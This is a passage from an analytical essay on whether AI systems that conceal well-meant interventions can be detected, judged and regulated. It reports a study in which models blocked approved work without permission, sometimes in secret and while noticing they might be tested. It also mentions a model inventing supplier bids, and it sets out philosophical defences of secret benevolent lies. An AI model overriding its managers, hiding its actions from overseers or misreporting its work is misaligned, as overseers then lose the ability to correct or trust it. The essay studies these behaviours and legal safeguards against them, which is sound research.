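Some models intervene without permission but say so. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) put 12 models in a simulated AI laboratory and gave each one ethical grounds to object to a project that its managers had already approved. In 240 runs, models blocked or changed the work without permission about 100 times, and in almost nine out of ten of those cases they told the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 11 of the 12 secret interventions.

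Both the open and the secret interventions came from models that disagreed with their managers on ethical grounds, and neither kind was for profit. A model can therefore be willing to override its operator without being willing to deceive it. The secret interventions hid the change from the people in charge, which made it harder to correct. In one of them, the model left its action out of a routine summary but admitted it when the project leader asked specific questions. That is better than the behaviour AISI found, but the disclosure still depended on someone knowing what to ask.

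The numbers don't rank the models fairly, because Lynch and colleagues were looking for scenarios that would produce failures and refined this one partly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 12 of that model's 20 runs, its output also mentioned that it might be in a test. Recognizing a possible test may change a model's behavior, but the sample was too small to show whether it made secret interventions more common.

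### A test of benevolent concealment

None of these tests combines a collective goal, an intervention that works better when hidden, and a duty to report it. GPT-4 had to report to a manager, but it was trading for a firm. Baltaji and Varshney's leaders had a collective goal, but did not control what others could see. The models in the simulated laboratory could choose whether to report what they had done, but hiding it did not make the work go better for the people they hid it from.

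A simulation of the fuel exchange could combine all three. The model would control the reserve of 60 units, write a daily bulletin for drivers and send a private report to a supervisor. Its goal would be to minimise unfilled orders during a ten-day pipeline fault.

With supply and demand as in the original example, quiet releases of 5 units a day would fill every order. If drivers knew about the fault from the start, the shortfall would be 350 units over the ten days, and orders for 290 units would go unfilled even after the reserve was used.

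The rules would let the model hide a release from drivers but require it to report it to the supervisor. Researchers could then vary how the supervisor responds to the report. The figures below assume that drivers react to news of the fault but not to a few unfilled orders.

| What the supervisor does | Unfilled orders if the model reports | Unfilled orders if it hides the release |
|---|---|---|
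| Keeps the report secret and does not interfere | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps it secret but holds back 40 units for hospitals | 30 | 0 |
| Does not interfere, but leaks the report to drivers one time in ten | 29 on average | 0 |

The model gains nothing by hiding the release from the first supervisor, so if it does so anyway, preventing panic cannot be the reason. The other two supervisors give it almost the same incentive to hide the release, but for different reasons. Hiding it more often from the supervisor who holds back fuel would suggest that the model was protecting its decision from correction, while fear of a panic would be the better explanation if it hid the release more often from the one who leaks.

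Further comparisons would help to establish why the model keeps quiet. Researchers could run the same test with drivers who never panic, and see whether the model still does so. They could replace the collective goal with a profit target, or remove the duty to report. They could also tell some models how drivers react to news and let others find out from experience, to see how easily a model detects that disclosure does harm.

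The simulation would record every release, so researchers would not have to rely on the model's account of its motives. They could compare that record with the bulletin and the private report, and count silence, omission, disguise and false statements separately. At the end, the supervisor could ask the model directly how much fuel was left and why, since models in earlier tests differed in whether they answered such questions honestly.

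Lynch and colleagues ran their scenario 20 times per model, which is too few to estimate a rate precisely. If a model hid a release in 10 of 20 runs, its true rate could plausibly be between 30 and 70 per cent. The same proportion in 200 runs would narrow the range to between 43 and 57 per cent. Even if a model never hid anything in 200 runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent. A system that intervened once a day and hid 1.5 per cent of its interventions would hide about five a year.

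Tests of finished models also cannot show what a system would learn from a reward over time. To study that, researchers could train a small model in the same simulation and reward it only for filling orders. If it learned to leave releases out of its reports when the supervisor held back fuel, but not when the supervisor never interfered, the reward would be the likely cause.

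## Moral arguments over deceiving people for their own good

Suppose the fuel exchange hides its release, nobody panics, and the pipeline reopens before the hospital needs the reserve. No experiment can settle whether the exchange still did something wrong. Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much happiness they produce overall, have the most reason to say it did not. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick worked out the implications of that view.

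### When secrecy could make an act right

In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick distinguished two kinds of exception to the rule against lying. Everyone could know about the first kind without harm. For example, a voter in a secret ballot may lie to someone who asks how he voted. If people stop believing what voters say about their votes, the ballot only becomes more secret. The second kind does good only while it is rare, so one lie may do good even if widespread lying would be a disaster.

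The ballot exception resembles a secret case, since the rule is public and only the vote is hidden. An exception that must stay rare is closer to a secret rule, because people who learned of it might copy it or stop trusting what they hear. Sidgwick concluded that it might be right to do in secret what would be wrong "in the face of the world", and that this opinion should itself be kept fairly secret.

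He called these conclusions paradoxical and thought real cases must be very rare. People can accept that some of their neighbours choose celibacy, because the wish to marry doesn't depend on thinking celibacy wrong. But people refrain from lying largely because they believe it is wrong, and that belief would fade if they came to accept lying whenever it seemed useful.

*Secrecy in consequentialism* (De Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2010) defends Sidgwick with examples. In one, a soldier with two young children deserts, and the fixed penalty is life in prison. Only one or two people know, all of them trusted by the general, who destroys the records, gives the soldier duties behind the front line and orders everyone to keep quiet. The army would fight less well if other soldiers learned that fathers could desert unpunished, but as long as they don't find out, the children keep their father and the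 army loses nothing.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer also accept a much harder case, in which a surgeon kills one patient and uses the organs to save four others. They think the killing would be right if the surgeon could be certain it would stay secret. They add that no real surgeon can be certain of that, so doctors should be told, even in private, never to consider such a killing. Many people will take this example as a reason to reject the theory. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that this reaction is good, because publicly condemning such acts has good effects.

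### Dirty hands and well-meant lies

The "dirty hands" defence, named after a play by Jean-Paul Sartre, holds that telling the truth is a real duty, but that an official may have to break it to prevent something worse. On this view, an official who is too squeamish to tell a lie that would serve the public has failed in a duty.

In *Should Economists Deceive?*, DeMartino (2020) sets out a defence of well-meant lying by economists before criticizing it. He lists ten circumstances that might justify such lying, including a crisis, a gap in expertise and the presumed consent of the people deceived.

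In a crisis, there may be no time for discussion, and the consequences of inaction may be terrible. The official lies first and defends the lie later, if at all. This reasoning could apply to the fuel exchange for the few days when news of the fault would start a panic.

The argument from expertise has no such time limit, because it allows experts to deceive the public for as long as the public cannot understand the truth, which may be forever. DeMartino compares this to a parent telling a frightened child that a good fairy guards the bed against dragons. An AI system that predicted the fuel market better than any driver or regulator could use this argument to justify permanent concealment.

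DeMartino's list also includes lying to decision-makers who are corrupt or have bad values. Only this item clearly supports hiding an intervention from a supervisor, and it is easy to abuse, since a system that disagreed with its supervisor could treat the disagreement as proof that the supervisor has bad values.

DeMartino's main example is Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 crisis. In July 2008 Bernanke told Congress that the government-sponsored mortgage companies were "in no danger of failing". In September the government had to rescue the two largest, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. DeMartino infers that Bernanke was trying to calm markets, because his statements became more reassuring as conditions worsened. But Bernanke may have been mistaken, and if he was lying, the lie did not prevent the rescue.

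A central banker's false assurance that "markets are stable" shows how hard it is to limit lies told for people's own good. DeMartino suggests reading the statement as a disguised request to act as if markets were stable. If the statement is judged by whether it works, a bigger lie is justified whenever a smaller one fails. The same reasoning would let government statisticians invent unemployment figures. DeMartino expects that most economists would object to invented figures but tolerate the central banker's lie. The unflattering explanation DeMartino suggests is that economists see through the central banker's lie but would be fooled by the invented figures.

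### Whether moral principles must be public

Immanuel Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its guiding principle cannot be made public. John Rawls required all ethical principles to be public. In his theory, fair principles are those people would agree to live under, and people cannot agree to principles they don't know about.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer object that this settles the matter by definition. Even if morality is defined as a public code, someone can still sensibly ask whether an act might be justified only if it stays secret. They accept that a person who acts in secret must be willing for anyone else in the same position to do the same, but they count the secrecy as part of that position.

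De Lazari-Radek and Singer make a different reply to Brad Hooker, a philosopher who judges acts by the rules that would do most good if nearly everyone accepted them. Hooker rejects secret exceptions even when they would do more good, but allows people to break a rule to prevent a disaster. They imagine a clever soldier who rightly abandons a hopeless position while his less able comrades obey an order to stay. If he explains his reasons on television, other soldiers will start to abandon positions they could have held. His exception may therefore have to stay secret to prevent another disaster.

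These replies show that publicity is a moral demand that needs its own defence, not part of the meaning of "moral". But the demand applies to principles, not to every act carried out under them, so it is less strict than it may seem. A rule that lets the fuel exchange release up to 5 units a day without announcing it would satisfy Kant and Rawls on this point, as long as the rule itself was published.

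### Ruling people without telling them

The British philosopher Bernard Williams objected to the kind of society that secret morality would create, in which a small class knows the real reasons for the rules and a large class merely follows them. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, he called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors.

Williams had made the political version of this argument in *Utilitarianism For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973). Suppose a government aims at the greatest total happiness and most of the public does not share that aim. The government then either ignores what people ask of it or has shaped them to want nothing from politics. Williams called both arrangements "inherently manipulative" and thought they would very probably need coercion to survive.

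De Lazari-Radek and Singer deny that paternalism is always wrong, but they concede much of Williams's practical point. Officials who cannot discuss a policy with the people it affects cannot hear from them what is wrong with it. They write that colonial administrators would tend to persuade themselves that whatever suited the empire was best for its subjects. De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore favour openness in most situations.

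The philosopher Sissela Bok thought officials could keep a secret without lying. Her example was a finance minister asked about a coming devaluation, an official cut in the currency's value. A truthful answer would let speculators sell the currency before the cut. Another philosopher, Stuart Hampshire, thought the minister need not answer honestly, but Bok, whom DeMartino quotes, thought it better "to refuse comment than to lie".

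Refusing to answer works only if the minister also refuses when no devaluation is planned, since otherwise the refusal reveals the plan. The fuel exchange could likewise tell everyone who asks that it never discusses current reserve levels. The hospital's fleet manager would still not know that the reserve was running down, but would know not to count on 60 units. If the exchange lied and said 60, the manager would have no reason to take precautions.

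### Paternalism, medicine and trust

The expertise argument would let economists deceive people for their own good, as doctors once could. In the older medical tradition, DeMartino writes, a doctor could deceive patients to spare them suffering or to get them to accept treatment. The patients' rights movement of the 1960s and 1970s challenged this. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a US federal appeals court held that a patient's right to decide determines how much a doctor must reveal. An oath that Yale medical students helped write in the 1990s commits doctors to helping patients make choices that fit their own values.

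DeMartino argues that economists should learn from this change. A deceived person loses a choice and the chance to resist, because they do not know anyone is steering them.

The comparison is weak because a diagnosis mostly concerns the patient, whereas a driver who learns of the fuel shortage may fill up and leave less for others. The exchange is protecting drivers from one another as much as from their own mistakes, so their right to know is harder to defend than a patient's. But this is no reason to deceive the fleet manager, who can take precautions without setting off a panic.

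DeMartino also warns that well-meant lies erode trust. A former member of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, who had himself been an economic consultant, told him in an interview never to trust one. Experiments that DeMartino cites give mixed results. In one study, people punished lies told for their own good even when the lies benefited them. In another, such lies increased trust, but the liar's good intentions were obvious, which is rare in economic policy.

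Once people know that a speaker approves of useful concealment, they have reason to doubt his other public statements, as Singer's case illustrates. He and de Lazari-Radek argue that publicly asking people to give 10 per cent of their income to the poor may raise more than asking for everything they can spare, even if the higher standard is correct. When Walker asked him about this in a 2023 interview, *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*, Singer said that he now publishes a scale that rises to a third of income, though he thinks the very wealthy should give more. He was open about the gap, but the economist Bryan Caplan, in Bet On It's *Singer and the Noble Lie*, still suspects him of hiding what his theory demands.

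Walker also asked for a historical example of a noble lie that had worked. Singer was sure some existed but could not think of one. The lack of an example is weak evidence against noble lies, because successful ones may never have come to light.

### What people can consent to

The complaint about paternalism would lose much of its force if the people concerned agreed to the concealment. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, who found in an experiment that people cooperated less when told their partner was a bot, argue that only the people who deal with such machines may decide to let them pass as human, and only by accepting a general policy in advance. Orchestras already have such a policy for auditions, in which players perform out of sight so that judges cannot favour men. But the researchers note that hidden auditions make hiring both fairer and more efficient, while a bot that passes as human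 may improve efficiency but undermine respect and dignity.

A policy like this could cover secret releases at the fuel exchange. Suppose the published rule lets the exchange release fuel during a shortage without announcing it, the exchange does so on 10 days in every 100, and drivers hoard only if they think a shortage is more likely than not. On a day with no announcement, a driver who knows the rule puts the chance of a shortage at 10 per cent and buys as usual. Drivers can therefore agree to the policy without undermining it. If the exchange needed secret releases on 60 days in 100, drivers would expect a shortage even without an announcement, and would hoard.

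Consent is much less useful for lies because, as DeMartino points out, asking people for permission to lie to them makes the lies less convincing. If the rule let the exchange announce that supplies were normal during a shortage, drivers would learn to ignore the announcement. Sidgwick's voter doesn't have this problem because the secret ballot works whether or not anyone believes him.

Most drivers might accept the rule because they would lose little, but their agreement does not bind the hospital, which could lose much more. The rule would be easier to justify if the hospital could obtain a guaranteed minimum before the rule took effect.

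A secret rule cannot have this kind of consent, because nobody can agree to a policy without knowing that it exists. An operator that claims people would agree if asked is answering for them. DeMartino accepts that consent from millions of people can only be presumed, and says that the presumption must be strong. Asking people would test the presumption, but would also make the rule public. If the rule still worked after that, there was no need to hide it, and if it stopped working, its success had depended on denying people the choice.

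People could instead authorise an independent body to approve rules whose contents they will not see. They would know that such rules might exist and would have consented to the arrangement, but their consent would not cover a rule hidden from the body itself.

### When the concealer is an AI system

In *When Can My AI Lie?*, Swaminathan and Danks (2023) argue that algorithms need to counteract a user's bias without the user's knowledge when the user's decisions affect other people, and they give an example from healthcare. The case for this is stronger than the case for deceiving someone for their own good, because it protects third parties. The people who deploy such an algorithm can know about the adjustment and check it. But if an AI system decided for itself which users were biased and hid its corrections from everyone, nobody could tell whether it had judged them fairly.

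Sidgwick and DeMartino wrote about people, but several of their arguments become stronger when applied to software. Sidgwick's defence of secrecy depends on exceptions staying rare. A program that hides one release may hide every release in similar conditions, in every market where it runs, so its concealment may not be rare. DeMartino argues that even a family doctor cannot know a patient's values well enough to decide for them, and that an economist cannot possibly know the values of millions. The benefits of concealment also grow with scale, as Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out for bots that many people use.

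Sidgwick also thought that society should generally condemn secrecy, because disapproval cannot restrain acts that nobody knows about. An official who lies in a crisis may later face an inquiry or lose their job. A program can't be punished this way, so the blame must fall on its operator, who may not have known about the lie. The promise to explain a crisis lie afterwards is therefore worth little unless the system keeps a record and a named person has to answer for the lie.

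The system may also be wrong about what is good for people. Williams warned that imperfect agents hold real political power, whatever a perfect judge of the general good might decide. Sidgwick himself observed that when a profession relaxes an ordinary moral rule, it usually does so for its members' convenience rather than the public good. Even if a program has no such motive, its score can leave out what people care about, as the fuel exchange's score left out the hospital.

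A score could leave out people's wish not to be deceived. De Lazari-Radek and Singer point out that if welfare means getting what one wants, deception makes a person's life worse even if they never find out, other things being equal. A system scored only on filled orders would lose no points for concealment. The operator could add a penalty, but would have to ask drivers and the hospital how large it should be.

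## Reporting duties that already exist

The moral case against a hidden intervention is weaker if the system keeps a record and a named person is accountable for what it did. Some laws already require part of this. Trading firms must record their orders, companies that use certain AI systems will have to keep logs, and the largest AI developers must report dangerous incidents. Legislators wrote these laws to address other problems. One test of whether the laws would expose benevolent concealment is whether a supervisor relying on them would have learned of the fuel exchange's quiet releases while there was still fuel in the reserve.

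### Records of algorithmic trading

Financial firms have some of the most detailed reporting duties. In the EU, under Article 17 of MiFID II, the main law on investment firms, a firm that trades by algorithm must notify the regulator in its home country and the regulator responsible for the exchange where it trades. The home regulator can demand, regularly or when it sees a need, a description of the firm's strategies, the limits on its programs, and details of how it tests them.

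High-frequency firms, which send large numbers of orders within fractions of a second, must also record every order, including those they cancel. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a technical standard, sets the format for these records and requires firms to keep them for five years. It also requires firms to test new programs away from the live market and introduce them under limits, such as a cap on the number of orders. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) added guidance on testing, governance and outsourcing. A related EU regulation, MiFIR, requires firms to report each completed trade by the end of the next working day and include a code for any algorithm that made the decision.

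In 2012, the US Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the creation of a central database called the consolidated audit trail. Two years earlier, in the "flash crash", share prices had plunged and recovered within minutes, and regulators had needed months to work out why. Exchanges and brokers must report every order in US shares and listed options to the database, along with every change, cancellation and trade, by 8 a.m. Eastern time on the next trading day.

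These records show what a program did but not why, so a regulator could not tell from them whether a market maker had bought fuel contracts to serve customers or to prop up the price. EU law on market abuse may treat propping up a price as manipulation even when the motive is kind, but the regulator would have to infer the purpose from the pattern of orders. A description of the firm's strategies would help only if the firm knew about the tactic, and it might not know if the program had learned the tactic by trial and error.

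The fuel exchange itself would escape all of this, because it sells physical fuel and not financial contracts.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation also contains the closest thing to a law on benevolent concealment. Companies with traded securities must normally publish price-sensitive news as soon as possible. A bank that needs emergency help from a central bank may delay only if publication would endanger the financial system as well as the bank, the delay is in the public interest, the bank can keep the news confidential, and the regulator has agreed. The regulator must check at least once a week that these conditions still hold. The Bank of England's secrecy about its loans to HBOS was not subject to weekly checks of this kind. The EU rule requires the party that wants to conceal information to get someone else's agreement. But the rule covers only financial institutions, and a bank can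 ask for permission only if its managers know about the information it would withhold.

### Logs under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. The list covers safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not petrol or diesel. It also leaves out trading and most pricing. It does cover a ride app that assigns jobs based on drivers' past behaviour, because managing workers is a listed use.

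In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software that serves only to optimise performance, make a service more efficient or automate it no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The developer determines a system's intended purpose, so a company that built software to balance a gas market could present it as a tool for efficiency. A regulator could object that a failure would leave homes without heating, but the two would still have to resolve the dispute.

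The same amendment postponed most high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to the official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Even if the list included petrol, a private exchange that launched in 2026 would remain exempt from the logging rules unless it significantly changed its software.

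*Article 12*, in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Act, requires that high-risk systems can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify dangerous situations and significant modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act lists the minimum entries only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Developers of other systems must work out which events are relevant.

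A log of the fuel exchange's inputs and outputs would show 5 units leaving the reserve each day. It might not show that the system had dropped the reserve line from its bulletin, or that it did so because demand rose whenever the line appeared. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* similarly argues that the usual logs record inputs, outputs, errors and tool use, but many serious failures come from confusion over who had delegated what and who was overseeing it. For the exchange, one such question would be whether any human had approved the releases.

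*Article 26* requires the company using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to keep the logs for at least six months and monitor how the system works. If the company has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the developer and the authorities without undue delay and stop using the system. Six months is short for investigating concealment, since Plenderleith reconstructed the Bank of England's secret lending from records that were four years old. Financial institutions must keep the logs as part of their existing regulatory records, and they satisfy the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them.

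Companies that must keep logs also don't have to send them to anyone unless a supervisor asks, which requires some suspicion that there is something to find. The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, stronger powers to ask. The Office can order companies to give it access to a system, explain the system and preserve data, and it can fine them for misleading answers. These powers cover systems built by the same company as the underlying general-purpose model, and systems inside the largest online platforms. They don't cover listed systems in energy supply, which national authorities supervise.

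The AI Office also has a limit of five years to act, counted from the day of the infringement or, if the infringement continues, from the day it stops. The period runs even if nobody has discovered the infringement, so a company could escape a penalty if the infringement stays hidden until the period ends.

### Telling people that they face an AI

*Article 50* of the EU AI Act (European Commission edition) has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers many systems that are not high-risk. Developers must make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. But the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that this duty does not cover systems that work only in the background. The part of the fuel exchange that sets prices and releases fuel would therefore be exempt.

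If the exchange also had a chat assistant, the assistant would have to tell the hospital's fleet manager that it was an AI. It could then say that the reserve held 60 units, whether or not that was true, without breaching this article. Most of the experiments on cooperation also tested only the disclosure that a system is an AI.

A different paragraph covers the daily bulletin. Text that an AI system generates to inform people about matters of public interest must carry a label, unless a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Commission says checking the spelling is not enough. A reviewer who knows the fuel market might well ask why the reserve line was missing, so the review required for the exemption could do more than the label to expose the omission.

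The AI Act also bans AI systems that use purposefully deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, but only if the distortion causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An operator who believed that hiding the shortage prevented harm would say that the ban did not apply.

### Incident reports when the harm never happened

The AI Act's main duty to give a supervisor information without being asked is in *Article 73*, in the European Commission's edition. The developer of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The limit is 10 days if someone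 has died, and two days for such an infrastructure disruption or for an infringement that harms people across several countries.

A quiet release that works would meet neither part of this definition. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended. For the first ten days, the fuel exchange performed as its designers intended, since every buyer got fuel, and nobody was harmed. The guidance lists "unexpected system behaviour" as an example of an incident, so a release that surprised the operator might meet the first part of the definition, but it would still have to cause harm to meet the second.

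The duty might not help much even after the plan failed. Suppose that Article 73 covered the exchange and that the pipeline stayed shut. On day thirteen, with the reserve empty, the region would run short and some of the hospital's vehicles would stop. Under the draft guidance, a disruption is serious if it seriously harms basic supplies. But it must also be irreversible, such as damage that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure or the permanent loss of essential records. The exchange could refill the reserve, so the shortage might not qualify.

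If a patient died on day 14 because no ambulance could reach them, the developer would have up to ten days after learning of the death to send a report, so the first report could reach the authority as late as day 24. A report on day 1 would have reached the authority while the reserve still had 55 units.

The developer might blame the pipeline. The authority would have a good answer under the draft guidance, where indirect causes count and the test is whether the harm would have happened without the incident. A hospital that had known about the releases could have filled its own tanks. But the developer has to recognise this link before it reports anything, and the deadlines start on the day someone at the company becomes aware of the incident. If the system has also hidden its releases from the company, the deadlines may never start.

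A rule triggered by harm therefore gives a supervisor a misleading sample, because it captures the concealed interventions that went wrong and omits those that appeared to work, including any that nearly failed. The supervisor cannot tell whether a bad outcome came from one of two concealed interventions or one of two hundred. The AI Act covers the most powerful general-purpose models separately, and reports on them can include data on near misses, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* indicates that this data must relate to a serious incident that has already happened.

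Other laws require disclosure even when no harm has occurred. The Dodd-Frank Act requires the Federal Reserve to publish every discount-window loan after about two years. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law, requires companies in essential sectors to report events that compromise a computer system's data or services and could cause severe disruption, even if they have not yet done so. Booking reserve fuel as pipeline deliveries might qualify because it falsifies data, but leaving a line out of a bulletin probably would not.

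It is also unclear how much Article 73 requires now. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the law firm Steptoe notes that the amendment left any dates it does not mention unchanged. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so until then it is hard to say which companies have to report anything.

### Deception as a trigger in California

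California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, governs the companies that build the most powerful AI models. It applies mainly to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using at least 10²⁶ calculations, but some of its duties also cover smaller companies that train models on that scale (McKay, *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*). According to Brookings, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public.

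Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth occurs when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer must then report it, even if nobody has been hurt and the model's motive was kind.

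Two limits would still leave the fuel exchange outside the law. The model must deceive its developer, so hiding a release from a company that merely uses the model would not count. The law also defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a few specified ways such as a cyberattack or evading human control. Quietly running down a regional fuel reserve is unlikely to come close to meeting that definition.

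The reports can be brief. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, says they must include the nature of the incident, its date and whether it involved a frontier model. Every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of any catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. SB 53 also forbids developers to lie about catastrophic risk, but the ban covers companies' own statements, not their models' outputs.

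### Rankings and prices

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state in their terms the main criteria their recommender systems use to choose or rank what people see, and any ways for users to change those criteria. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess their risks and pay for an independent audit every year. They must explain how their algorithms work if the European Commission asks.

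Disclosing ranking factors gives users the general rule but doesn't show how it is applied in individual cases. Suppose a marketplace's terms state that its rankings depend on price, distance and availability. During a shortage, its system could give distance more weight for a week to spread demand between sellers, and the terms would still be accurate. An auditor might notice the change months later. A platform must give a seller reasons when it demotes a listing for being illegal or breaking its terms, but that duty doesn't cover a demotion meant to calm a market.

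New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act covers businesses that use a customer's personal data to set that customer's price. *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* (Volokh, 2025) quotes the notice they must show: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." The fuel exchange would not have to show this notice if it raised everyone's price to discourage hoarding. It would have to if it charged more to drivers who had hoarded before, but those drivers would learn only that it had used their data, not that there was a shortage.

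The National Retail Federation sued, arguing that the notice violates the First Amendment by forcing businesses to speak. Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case in October 2025, and the federation appealed (MLex, *US retail group appeals New York algorithmic-pricing law ruling*, 2025). The WLF, a legal group that supports the retailers, argues in *National Retail Federation v. James* (2026) that the state never showed that such prices harm the public. The privacy group EPIC (2026) supports the law and describes companies using personal data to work out the most each person would pay.

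In August 2026 the court hearing that appeal struck down a different law, which had made food delivery apps give restaurants their customers' names, addresses and orders. According to Reuters' *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps’ data unconstitutional* (2026), the judges objected that the apps had to disclose information about their customers, not just about their own services. A duty to report a system's own interventions looks safer by that test, especially if the reports go to a regulator and leave out data about individual customers. But the question is not settled, and Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, sees a newer federal ruling as a sign that personalised-pricing laws will face more such challenges.

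Some legislators have moved from requiring disclosure to banning personalized pricing. Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* reports that New York's city council voted overwhelmingly to stop companies from using personal data to charge customers different prices for the same thing. Such a ban would stop the exchange from charging past hoarders different prices, but would not require it to disclose anything else it did.

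### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who must report | What | To whom | How soon | What would escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiFID II, Article 17 | Firms that trade by algorithm | That they do so; strategies, tests and order records | Financial regulators | Details and records on request | The purpose of a trade; markets in physical goods |
| US consolidated audit trail | Exchanges and brokers | Every order and trade in US shares and listed options | A database open to regulators | By 8 a.m. the next trading day | The purpose of a trade; other markets |
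| AI Act, Articles 12 and 26 | Companies that use high-risk AI | Logs, kept for at least six months; risks they identify | Authorities | Logs on request; risks without undue delay | Most economic coordination; older systems; reasons missing from the log |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Developers of AI that deals directly with people | That it is an AI | The people concerned | By the first interaction | Background systems; everything the AI does |
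| AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk AI | Serious incidents | National authorities or the AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days after learning of them | Interventions that prevented harm, or seemed to |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | Deceiving an operator; harm below the level of catastrophe |
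| Digital Services Act | Online platforms | Main ranking criteria; yearly audits of the largest | Users; the European Commission | Criteria at all times | Individual changes within the stated criteria |
| New York pricing law | Businesses that set prices from personal data | A fixed notice | Customers | With the price | Price changes for everyone; the reason for any price |

### Developers' own rules

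The laws bind companies, but AI developers also write rules about the conduct of the models themselves. These rules do not require anyone to report to a public authority.

Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with. This includes white lies and false impressions created with true statements. Claude may still decline to share information, for example because the company using it has a legitimate business reason. If Claude ran the fuel exchange, it could keep quiet about the reserve, but it could not tell the fleet manager that the reserve held 60 units. It also could not try to mislead the manager by pointing out that it had filled every order that week.

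Claude should be more forthcoming with its "principals" than with others. These are the parties whose instructions it follows: Anthropic, the operator and users. Claude should volunteer its reasoning and anything relevant to safety to them, and should not undermine their ability to correct it. This would rule out hiding the releases from the operator. A regulator is not normally a principal, so Claude has no similar duty to volunteer information to it, though it still should not lie to it. Anthropic also wants Claude, for now, to basically rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. If the operator decided to keep the releases from its regulator, Claude would be expected to object but not to inform the regulator.

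OpenAI reorganised its equivalent, the Model Spec, in October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists honesty and transparency among five values but makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Models should normally treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people want, within boundaries set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight. Hiding releases from the operator would be hard to reconcile with this. It is less clear that silence towards drivers would conflict with it, since the operator could want that silence. The 2025 version was more specific and told models not to mislead users by withholding facts that would materially change their understanding, unless the user had asked for this.

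These documents describe how developers want their models to behave, but training does not always achieve it. Claude Opus 5, for example, made up supplier bids in a vending simulation after Anthropic had published its constitution. The documents also do not cover some systems that might coordinate a market, such as planners trained from scratch to maximise a score, like the one in the pool game.

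### Objections to reporting duties

Cost has been the most effective objection. EU legislators postponed the high-risk duties in the 2026 amendment, writing that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". The US audit trail cost roughly $250 million to run in 2024, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the plan for dividing the bill between exchanges and brokers. The audit trail's cost is a poor guide to the expense of reporting interventions, because the trail stores every order in a huge market. The fuel exchange already measures what leaves its reserve, and would have had only ten releases to report in ten days.

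Companies also worry about trade secrets, since a full account of how a system intervenes could help a rival copy it or a trader exploit it. Most of these laws therefore restrict who sees the report. Trading firms give their strategies to a regulator and not to the market. The California Legislature exempted SB 53 incident reports from the state's public records law, although officials can share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders cannot check whether the regulator acted on them. From 2027 California will publish a yearly summary with the names removed, which will at least show how many incidents developers reported.

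A third complaint is that nobody will read the reports. The Commission's draft guidance gives this as a reason for limiting Article 73 to serious incidents, because authorities would otherwise receive information that required no action. The concern is fair, but a rule could use a trigger other than harm. For example, it could require a report only when a system draws more than a set amount from a shared reserve without announcing it.

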